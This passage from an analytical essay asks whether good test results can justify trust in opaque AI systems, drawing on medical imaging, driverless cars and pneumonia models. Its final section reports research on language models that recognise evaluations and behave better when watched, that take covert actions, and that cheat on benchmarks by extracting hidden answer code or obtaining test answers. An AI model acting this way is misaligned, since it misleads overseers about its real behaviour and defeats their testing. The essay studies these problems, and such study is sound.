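Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied the theory to medicine, using the example of an opaque system that calculates chemotherapy doses. If the system is reliable, staff have good reason to believe that a dose is right. An explanation tool can't supply this reason, they argue, because the tool is also opaque and would itself need explaining.

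That argument also works against their own view. If a good record can justify belief in an opaque network, it could also justify belief in an opaque explanation tool. Some saliency maps did badly when Adebayo and colleagues tested them, but that problem is separate from whether the tools are themselves opaque. Durán and Jongsma eventually include transparency among the signs of reliability and even call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that their theory doesn't require it.

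They also distinguish believing a result from acting on it. Suppose a reliable system predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the prediction and are trying to keep the baby safe. More evidence about the system's accuracy might not settle their disagreement.

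### A classifier with a high score that nobody should believe

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and argues that accuracy is only one sign of reliability. He sorts the signs into technical performance, fit with scientific knowledge and practice, and acceptance by other researchers after debate and repeated tests.

Durán's main example is a network that two computer scientists built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, of which roughly 1,120 showed people with no convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a common measure, which means that, given one photograph from each group, the network would rate the criminal's as more criminal about 95% of the time. Durán instead takes the score to mean that the network was right about 95% of the time. When its makers shuffled the labels and trained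 it again, it did no better than guessing, so the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

Durán nevertheless calls the network unreliable because its categories have no connection to what researchers know about the laws, courts and social conditions that determine whether someone is a criminal. He also doubts, in a footnote, that the network would do as well on a larger and more varied set of photographs. If its accuracy fell on other photographs, better testing would reveal the problem, as London would expect. If its accuracy held up, Durán would be rejecting an accurate system because it doesn't fit with established knowledge. Hinton could not accept that, and London could accept it only with qualifications, since he thinks established theories are often worse than tested results.

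A high share of correct answers can also hide a high share of errors among the people a system flags. Suppose the network really is right about 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else, and the police use it on 10,000 people, of whom 100 are criminals. It will flag 95 of the criminals and 495 of the others. About 84% of the people it flags will be innocent, although 95% of its answers are correct. The network would still meet Durán's definition of a reliable algorithm, which is one whose outputs are true most of the time.

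Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, usefully revise the theory to require more accuracy when the moral stakes are higher and to distinguish false alarms from missed cases. A program that suggests songs could be wrong half the time without harming anyone, but one used to accuse people of crimes needs a very low rate of false alarms.

They also argue that reliability belongs to the system and its user together. Their example is a rescue robot that helps police investigate places such as a suspected bomb laboratory. If the screen shows "door, 100%", a new user may be certain there is a door, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The robot's radiation map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so an officer who doesn't know this could misread it in a contaminated laboratory. The same output can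 therefore lead one person to a justified belief and another to an unjustified one.

Most users can't judge a developer's evidence, so Schmidt and Blatt propose independent certifiers. The certifiers would need a description of the system's main parts, the choices its designers made, and the problems the designers expect. The proposal therefore still requires some transparency about what the engineers did, though not about what the network learned. Schmidt and Blatt also doubt that reliability can replace explanation in every sensitive case.

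### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis are a good test of this view because their crashes can be counted even though nobody can fully explain how their neural networks interpret a street. In a 2025 article in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, researchers at the taxi company Waymo compared its cars with human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. Over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, the cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. The company has since reported similar reductions over 127 million miles, up to September 2025.

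These are large differences, and Waymo takes its crash data from reports it must file with the American road-safety regulator. But its own staff made the comparison, and nobody randomly assigned trips to Waymo's cars or human drivers. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat.

The study also covers too few miles to support strong conclusions about deaths. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or three in 275 million. If the cars were exactly as dangerous as people, the chance of no deaths over that distance would be e⁻³, or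 about 5%. So the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. Over the study's 56.7 million miles, we would expect human drivers to cause only about 0.6 deaths.

A system can also perform well on average and still have a simple fault. In late 2025, the regulator investigated Waymo's cars for driving past stopped school buses, and the company recalled its software to correct this. Continued auditing caught the fault, but only after the cars were already on the road around schoolchildren.

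### Breast screening in Sweden

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to this procedure or to one in which an AI program first rated each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists then read those rated 10, and one read the rest. The program also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists made every decision about whether to call a woman back.

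The trial's final results appeared in *The Lancet* in early 2026. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between a clear mammogram and the next scheduled one.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

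Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and false alarms did not rise significantly. The rate of interval cancers fell by 12%, but allowing for chance, the true effect could be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial showed, as it had set out to, that the AI system was not much worse on this measure, but it did not show that the system was better.

The interval cancers matter because screening can find tumours that would never have caused trouble, and treating these does harm. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore either have turned up at a later screening or never have caused trouble, and it will take longer follow-up to tell which. The trial also used one AI program in one country, so it doesn't fully meet London's condition about varied data. It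 does well on his other conditions because it tested a specified task on new patients, against current care, and measured more than whether the program agreed with a label.

### Could a less accurate system be better for patients?

The Swedish trial tested radiologists and the program together. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue that this combination is what matters, and that London's case for accuracy overlooks it. A diagnosis helps a patient only if a doctor believes it and acts on it well.

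People often reject a computer's advice even after seeing it outperform them, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. According to Hatherley and colleagues, it is most common among experts, among people who have seen the system make a mistake, and when the system seems opaque. So doctors might ignore an accurate black box and follow a slightly less accurate system they understand.

Suppose doctors alone judge 80% of patients correctly, a black box 95%, and a readable model 90%. If doctors follow the black box half the time and otherwise use their own judgement, they will be right for 87.5% of patients (half of 95 plus half of 80). If they follow the readable model nine times in ten, they will be right for 89%. The black box would lead to more correct judgements only if doctors followed it more than 60% of the time. This assumes that doctors are no better than chance at knowing when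 to overrule the system. If readability also helped them catch the model's errors, the readable model would do even better.

Hatherley and colleagues add that accuracy isn't always what doctors want most. In one study, some pathologists saw an AI tool as a way to draw their attention to suspicious parts of an image, which they would then judge for themselves. One said the tool didn't have to be very accurate. Even if the preference for readable systems is a prejudice, designers who want doctors to use their systems have a reason to consider it.

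London has a good answer to much of this. He asks for trials that compare a system with current care and measure patients' health, and such a trial would show whether doctors' ignoring the black box made it less useful. He calls a general preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" only when there is no concrete assurance that another benefit makes up for the lost accuracy. A trial in which patients did better with a readable model would provide that assurance. London could also say that hospitals should train doctors out of a habit that harms patients before buying a worse system to accommodate it. Patients might agree with him. Hatherley and colleagues mention a study of citizens' juries whose members were less inclined to favor explanations over accuracy in health care than in other areas.

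The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what to do before a trial has taken place. London would start with the more accurate system, while Hatherley and colleagues think it is often uncertain which system will help patients more. Experiments on explanations give Hatherley and colleagues only limited support. Heat maps barely helped the clinicians Jabbour and colleagues studied, though a heat map added to an opaque model differs from a model that a doctor can read from start to finish. In the Swedish trial, radiologists found more cancers with the help of an opaque program, but they had no readable program to compare it with.

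A direct comparison would assign doctors at random to one kind of system or the other and follow their patients. If the true figures were 87.5% and 89%, as in the example, it would need about 7,200 patients in each group, by the formula used for Hinton's surgeon.

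## What can a good test record fail to show?

The cheque reader got 98% of its test images right. If the test had 10,000 images, chance would shift the score by only about 0.3 percentage points either way, so the network's accuracy on similar images is very probably between 97.7% and 98.3%. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes this kind of estimate as machine learning's standard way of establishing reliability. It uses only a system's results, so it works just as well if nobody understands the system's weights.

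A test record gives a reliable estimate of how a system will perform in use only if the test cases are a fair sample of the cases it will meet. Researchers call a mismatch between the two sets of cases a distribution shift. The test's answer key must also be correct, and the system must behave the same way in tests as in use, which is doubtful for language models that can recognise a test.

### Failures too rare to appear

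Suppose the network reads 3,000 cheques without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

which is about 5% when n × p is 3. This gives statisticians their rule of three: after n trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 trials, that is one in 1,000. A network that fails exactly that often would still have a 5% chance of a perfect result, and one that fails once in 2,000 cheques would have a 22% chance. At a bank that handles a million cheques a day, the second network would misread 500 of them daily. Kalra and Paddock used the same calculation for driverless cars.

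If the network makes one mistake in the 3,000 trials, the bound rises to about one in 630. The engineers will want to correct the mistake, but retraining gives them a new network, so they have to start counting trials again.

The rule also requires the trials to be independent. If 30 customers wrote all 3,000 cheques, the test is much weaker evidence, because someone who writes an odd 2 tends to write it every time. The rule also applies separately to each group of cases. If only 30 of the cheques came from a branch with an old scanner, a perfect result on them shows only that the error rate there is probably below 10%.

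### Asthma and pneumonia

A large test can also measure the wrong thing. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a project from the mid-1990s in which researchers from several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The researchers trained several kinds of model on patients' records. On one set of records, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of a patient's features, scored 0.77, on a measure where guessing would score 0.5. The network for spotting criminals' faces scored 0.954 on the same measure.

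Another model was less accurate than the network but consisted of readable rules. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but those the researchers asked said the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that patients with asthma probably also noticed trouble with their breathing sooner and got to hospital faster.

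An accuracy test could not have revealed the danger, because the patients in the test had received the same care. Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, but 25% would die if they stayed at home. A model that predicts a 5% risk matches the test records, and one that predicted 25% would get a worse score. But a hospital that uses the first model to decide whom to send home will send home people who badly need treatment.

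The team decided not to use the neural network on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they didn't know what else the network had learned. If pregnant women had also received extra care, the network might rate them as low-risk too. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

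Because the rule-based model had learned the asthma pattern, the researchers inferred that the network had too. That is reasonable, since logistic regression also picked up the pattern, but it doesn't confirm that the network had learned it.

### Was opacity to blame?

London argues that the problem was the task, not the network's opacity. The records showed who died under the hospital's usual care, so a model trained on them could not be expected to predict who would die without it. Used properly, such a model might help doctors find patients who are likely to die despite usual care and so need more. London adds that if the records had included each patient's treatment, even a simple system would have learned that asthma is very dangerous without intensive care. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) also says that a model retrained with this information would probably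 show asthma raising the risk.

This would work only if the records included enough asthma patients who did not go to intensive care. If nearly all asthma patients went, a model would have almost no cases to learn from about what happens without it. Caruana and colleagues point out that it would usually be unethical to change patients' care just to collect better data.

Caruana agrees with much of London's diagnosis. He says an insurer estimating future costs would be right to use the asthma pattern, and that the problem is in the data, not in machine learning. They disagree about how anyone would discover the problem. London requires developers to specify the task and check that their data suit it. Someone doing this carefully might have asked, without needing a readable model, whether records of treated patients could answer a question about untreated ones. But by Caruana's account, the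 issue came up only after the rule had surprised the researchers.

London also requires a prospective trial, which could have exposed the problem if the researchers had analysed asthma patients separately. Detecting a difference between death rates of 5% and 25% takes about 46 asthma patients in each group, by the formula used for Hinton's surgeon. In the group sent home, 11 or 12 of them would die, compared with about two in the other group. In practice, doctors would probably have overruled the model first, because they already knew that asthma was dangerous.

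They might have been slower to notice other patterns. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the original data sets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a readable additive model that also included terms for a few pairs of features. It scored 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and a random forest (0.846). It also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower-risk, and the researchers suspected that these patients too had received earlier or more aggressive care. Caruana believes that the 1990s network had also learned the chest-pain pattern, and that nobody knew because the rule-based model had no rule about it.

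This is good evidence that readable models help people find faults, but the hospital didn't have to use one on patients to get that benefit. It could have used the readable model to find suspicious patterns and then checked the neural network for them, by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in a patient's record and seeing whether the predicted risk fell. The records had only 46 features, so the researchers could have tried changing every feature, and all 1,035 pairs, without a readable model, though a doctor would still have had to recognise which results were wrong.

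### Networks that recognise the hospital

Images don't come with a list of 46 meaningful features to check. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes a network that answered questions about pictures about as accurately as the best humans. When researchers asked it whether a window had drapes, it looked at the bottom of the picture first and stopped if it found a bed. In its training pictures, windows with drapes were probably often in bedrooms. The bed is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason that doesn't hold elsewhere. Using it would raise the network's score on a test with similar pictures.

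Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, studied shortcuts in networks that detect pneumonia, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a group of hospitals in Indiana. Their labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on those from Indiana.

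A program could do well on the first test without using any information about the patients' lungs. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Zech and colleagues found that rating every Mount Sinai patient as higher-risk than every NIH patient would score 0.861. The hospital system was also easy to identify from the images, since a network they trained to do so was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from either place.

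To test whether the pneumonia networks used this information, the researchers assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each place, and varied how common pneumonia was in each half. When it was equally common in both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its home test. When it was about ten times as common in one half, the network's home score rose, but the improvement didn't carry over to Indiana. A hospital choosing between these networks by home score would have picked the one that had learned where the patients came from.

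The score for Indiana is imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia. The true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. Networks did worse at outside hospitals in only three of the five comparisons.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), who swapped the left and right markers on X-rays, found a larger drop in their COVID-19 networks. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* traces the drop to how the images were collected. As in several published studies, the 408 positive X-rays came from journal articles and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources was a perfect clue to the diagnosis. The researchers also built a second data set from a single region of Spain, expecting it to contain fewer such clues, but networks trained on it also did poorly elsewhere. Simpler models had the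 same problem.

Testing at another hospital may miss a shortcut that also works there. Patients' shoulders tended to be nearer the top edge in the positive images. When DeGrave and colleagues moved the shoulders up in a negative image, the network rated COVID-19 as more likely. Patients' positions differed similarly in the Spanish data, so some of the accuracy that remained in the outside test could have come from posture, much as in the case Oh and Jin imagined.

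DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should require explanation tools before using such systems. Saliency maps helped them decide what to alter, but a map can only show which parts of an image a network relies on. The researchers also found that networks can predict a patient's sex from an X-ray. If a network used sex as a clue, the map might highlight an area of the chest that looks like good evidence of disease.

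### Equal scores, different networks

Networks tend to learn shortcuts that improve accuracy on their training data. They can also differ in ways that the training data don't determine. Suppose one corner pixel is blank in every image used to train the cheque reader. Its value is always zero, so its weights never affect the output. The slope of the loss for those weights is therefore also zero, and the training rule described earlier leaves them at their random starting values. Two networks with different starting weights can then get the same score on any test where the corner is blank. If the bank buys a scanner that leaves a grey speck there, one network may misread cheques that the other reads correctly.

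D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different networks with equally good test scores. Breiman had noticed such networks, and D'Amour and colleagues measured how well they perform when the cases change. They trained 50 image-recognition networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training, and adapted a larger network to the same task 30 times. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

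| Test images | 50 smaller networks | 30 larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Objects in varied settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On ordinary photographs, the smaller networks scored almost the same. On pixelated ones, the range within two standard deviations of their average score was about 15% to 25%. A network's score on the ordinary photographs gave little indication of how well it would perform on the altered ones.

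Heavy pixelation is an extreme test, and nobody should rely on a network that is right only a fifth of the time. The photographs of objects in varied settings are more realistic, and the networks' accuracy differed much less on them. But two of the smaller networks disagreed on 51% of these photographs on average, compared with 16% of the ordinary ones. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because networks that make more mistakes have more chances to disagree.

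D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem in medicine when they trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease. The networks differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training, but their scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera they hadn't seen in training than on the standard test. Two of them estimated risk with similar accuracy for four familiar cameras but with clearly different accuracy for the new one. London is therefore right to require that such a network be tested with varied equipment, but the hospital would have to repeat the test every time the developer retrained the network, even on the same data.

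Language models had the same fault. The researchers trained models to work out whom a pronoun referred to. All of them were right between 96.0% and 96.5% of the time, but they differed substantially in how much they relied on stereotypes about which jobs men and women do.

These experiments on images and language used models that are small by current standards, so they can't show how common the problem is in today's products. The larger image networks did better on every test in the table, which suggests some of these failures become rarer as models improve. But their scores still varied much more on altered images than on ordinary ones. Huang and Grote wrote in 2026 that machine learning remains full of systems that do very well in training but fail in real settings, either because conditions have changed or because the systems use misleading information.

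### When the answer key is wrong

A test can also mislead when the labels used to score it are wrong. Mount Sinai's X-rays came with written reports but no labels, so Zech and colleagues labelled 405 reports by hand and trained a program to label the rest. In a check on 122 reports, the program disagreed with the human labels about pneumonia in 14, or about one in nine. The researchers then retrained the program on all 405 reports, which may have improved it. If the final labels were still wrong about as often, a network that was right about every patient would score below 90%. To score higher, a network would have to reproduce some of the labelling mistakes.

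Even an answer key without mistakes may record the wrong thing. Huang and Grote mention systems that use the past cost of people's medical care to estimate how much care they need. Suppose two people are equally ill, but the second has trouble getting to a doctor, so their care costs less. A system that predicts both people's costs perfectly will get a perfect score, but it will underestimate how much care the second person needs. More test cases won't reveal this error if they all use cost as the answer.

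### Would better tests be enough?

People who want to judge systems by performance can reply that tests at other hospitals or on altered images exposed most of these faults. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which include comparing results for different groups, changing the conditions, and altering one detail of a case to see whether the answer changes. They also suggest that developers can get networks that pass such tests without giving up accuracy on the ordinary one. If 50 networks have the same ordinary score, a developer can keep the one that does best on the stress tests.

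But somebody has to decide which tests to run. Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient, such as whether they have asthma, divide patients into 1,024 groups. Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases in every group would take 3,000 patients from each, or more than three million in total. Even then, the important difference might be an eleventh fact that nobody recorded.

Improving a network can take the same kind of knowledge. Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a network to ignore whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient front to back or back to front. The network did better than a standard one on X-rays from other hospitals, but the researchers first had to suspect that the beam's direction mattered.

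People sometimes become suspicious of a system after looking inside it. In 1996, according to Nautilus, Adrian Thompson of Sussex University had a program design a circuit to tell two audio tones apart. The circuit worked almost perfectly, but Thompson found that it needed several components that weren't connected to the rest. It relied on electrical interference between neighbouring parts, and it failed when he copied it onto other components or changed the temperature. Further tests with the same two tones in the same room would not have revealed these weaknesses, but an engineer who saw the disconnected parts would have known something was odd.

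In other cases, people can choose good tests without understanding the system. Anyone who knew that all the positive COVID-19 images came from one source and all the negative ones from another could have predicted trouble before training began. Similarly, an eye clinic knows that it may buy a new camera. Huang and Grote report that some philosophers see explanations as only a sanity check, and think it more efficient to prepare the data better or to detect cases unlike those in training. Such a detector might well have flagged photographs from the new camera. It would not have flagged the pneumonia patients with asthma, because their treatment would have changed but the training records contained plenty of similar people.

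People who think performance alone can justify trust can best defend that view with a trial in the place where the system will be used. Researchers then don't have to guess which cases matter, because the patients who come in are the right sample. Such a trial, like the Swedish mammography trial, will reveal faults common enough to affect its results, including shortcuts nobody thought of. It reveals much less about rare failures, small groups of patients, or what will happen after the hospital changes its equipment or the developer retrains the network.

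For these cases, testers need some idea of where to look, and even an imperfect explanation can help. If a saliency map or a readable model trained on the same records suggests a fault that isn't there, they lose only the time it takes to check. If it suggests nothing, they haven't learned much, since an explanation can miss a fault, as the rule-based model of the 1990s did when it had no rule about chest pain.

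## What is a test worth when the system can tell it is being tested?

The pneumonia networks would have processed the same X-ray the same way in a test and in a clinic. Their test scores were misleading because the clinic's X-rays were different. Large language models raise a further problem, because they can respond differently to the same request if it looks like a test.

Anyone who trusts a system for its performance assumes that its behaviour under test is a fair sample of its behaviour in use. This holds for a bridge, because its steel bends as much under parked lorries as under traffic of the same weight. It also holds for a drug. Knowing they are in a trial can change how patients feel, so researchers give some of them a dummy pill and don't tell anyone who got which, but the trial doesn't affect the drug molecule itself. The assumption may fail for a language model, because the model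 works from the text in front of it, and that text may contain signs of a test, such as an obstacle that seems to be there on purpose.

Even a simple machine can violate the assumption. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and fully controlled pollution only during the test. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can develop something similar without anyone intending it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that OpenAI's o3 model began to reason about its evaluation during training meant only to make it more capable.

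Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. The term implies only that something in the model's workings differs between tests and real use, not that the model is conscious. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports such a difference in every model it examined.

### What recognition does to a score

Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in all of those. When it takes a case to be real, it misbehaves 5% of the time, for instance by telling a user that it ran checks it never ran. Testers see misbehaviour only in the tests it fails to recognise:

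10% × 5% = 0.5%

Users encounter the full 5% rate, as long as the model never mistakes real work for a test. Running more tests would only measure the wrong rate, 0.5%, more precisely. A thousand tests would turn up about five cases, and 100,000 would turn up about 500.

The table compares this model, C, with two others.

| Model | Tests it recognises | Misbehaviour testers see | Misbehaviour users meet |
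|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 2% | 2% |
| B | 50% | 2.5% | 5% |
| C | 90% | 0.5% | 5% |

A company that chose by test results would pick C over A and get two and a half times as much misbehaviour. A developer that replaced B with C would report a fivefold improvement, although nothing had changed for users.

If testers knew that C recognised 90% of tests, they could divide 0.5% by the remaining 10% and get the true figure, 5%. If they thought it recognised only half, they would get 1%. They therefore need to know how often a model recognises tests and what it does when it recognises one.

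### How often models recognise tests

Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the measure used for the X-ray networks, where guessing would score 0.5. Each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. In *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Constantin (2026) reports on work by Neo Research in which two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could also tell tests from real use.

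These scores depend partly on style. All the models that Li and colleagues compared tended to judge conversations written by Claude models as more like real use. The scores also come from asking the models directly, and a model that can tell a test from real use when asked may never consider the question while working. The researchers present their results as a measure of ability and don't claim that models act on it.

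A model may recognise tests more often than it mentions them, so counting mentions gives only a minimum. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, called out its testers or refused to answer about 13% of the time, according to the Transformer news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. Anthropic has since used interpretability tools to look for recognition that a model doesn't mention. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the records from Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. For three earlier models, the figures were 36%, 35% and 32%.

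cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't report whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made, or by how much. Without this, nobody can use the 43% to correct a test score. A choice that depended on recognising a test could be a refusal to deceive someone, or just a decision to mention the test.

### Does recognition change what models do?

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained models to read and reason about a set of rules against covert actions before acting. They defined covert actions as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for a smaller model, o4-mini.

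OpenAI warned that better recognition of tests might have affected these results. The researchers checked by editing the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being tested, and less common when they added them. This is good evidence that recognition reduced covert actions, but recognition probably doesn't explain the whole drop. After the training, o3 mentioned being tested in only 4.5% of runs, up from 2.3%. Recognition could account for most of the fall in covert actions from 13% to 0.4% only if o3 recognised far more tests than it mentioned.

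Anthropic's researchers tried to measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour when the model doesn't mention it. In Sonnet 4.5 they found internal features for ideas such as fake or suspicious content, which had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed these features, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, and Transformer reports that Anthropic therefore concluded that recognising tests explained only part of the improvement. Anthropic didn't think the model was trying to fool anyone, and suspected that recognising a test made its ethical principles more prominent. Even so, tests would make the model look better than it is in use.

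Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the company's finding that suppressing the model's recognition of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, especially going along with harmful instructions. Anthropic gave two possible reasons. The model might be easier to misuse in practice than in tests. Or it might detect misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, including with real users. In that case the researchers had disabled a safeguard that works in ordinary use, and the original test measured the model's ordinary behaviour more accurately.

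*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a comparison from the same document. After the alteration, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but less often than Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic hadn't altered the other three models for this comparison, so they may have misbehaved less because they recognized the tests.

A simpler experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. On one task designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, and in 7% after peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose this line because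 it had seemed the most revealing in earlier experiments. Telling a model that it is being tested is also different from letting it work this out for itself.

### When tests make a model look worse

Recognizing a test can also lower a model's safety score. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published in November 2026. They compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real programming work. All six respected the warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, so they sometimes mistook real work for a test.

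This is probably because many of them guessed wrongly what the test was for. Some treated the warning as a planted instruction that they were supposed to resist, and these attempts respected it only 22.8% of the time, compared with 61.3% for attempts that guessed the purpose correctly. The two kinds of attempt may have differed in other ways, and Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that they could only roughly match test cases to real ones. Still, the result means testers can't assume that the true rate of misbehaviour is higher than the one they measured.

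Even so, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use. A test may therefore rank models correctly even when it gets each model's rate wrong. But this isn't guaranteed, since the test in the table above wrongly ranked C ahead of A.

Other research suggests that recognising a test sometimes makes little difference to how a model behaves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. The effect seems to vary with the model and the task, so a correction worked out for one test may not suit another. The paper also notes that an outside evaluator declined to assess one model's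 alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

### A score between 11 and 270 hours

Testers may not agree on what counts as a correct answer. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do a task that the model completes half the time. It is not how long the model can keep running (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR used more than 100 programming tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

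GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or breaks the task's rules instead of solving the problem. For example, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
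| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how testers count cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on six and fails one. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 90% if it counts as success, and 75% if the testers discard the six tasks where it cheated. Discarding them leaves only four tasks to judge by. For several of METR's most informative long tasks, discarding the cheating attempts left no data at all.

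The right rule for scoring cheating depends on what people want to know. A customer who needs working software gets nothing from a program that copies the expected answer, so cheating should count as failure. A regulator worried about dangerous abilities wants to know what the model could do if it solved the problem properly, and a run in which it cheated doesn't show that it was unable to do so. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. It relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

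Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a similar problem with a test that requires finding obscure facts online. In some cases, Opus 4.6 recognised which test it was taking and obtained the test's answers. A grader who checked only whether its answers were right would have given it full marks.

These cases pose a problem for Hinton's claim that regulators need only a system's results. METR had to examine how the model reached its answers before it could decide which ones were correct. It needed much less than a full explanation of the network, but more than the outputs alone.

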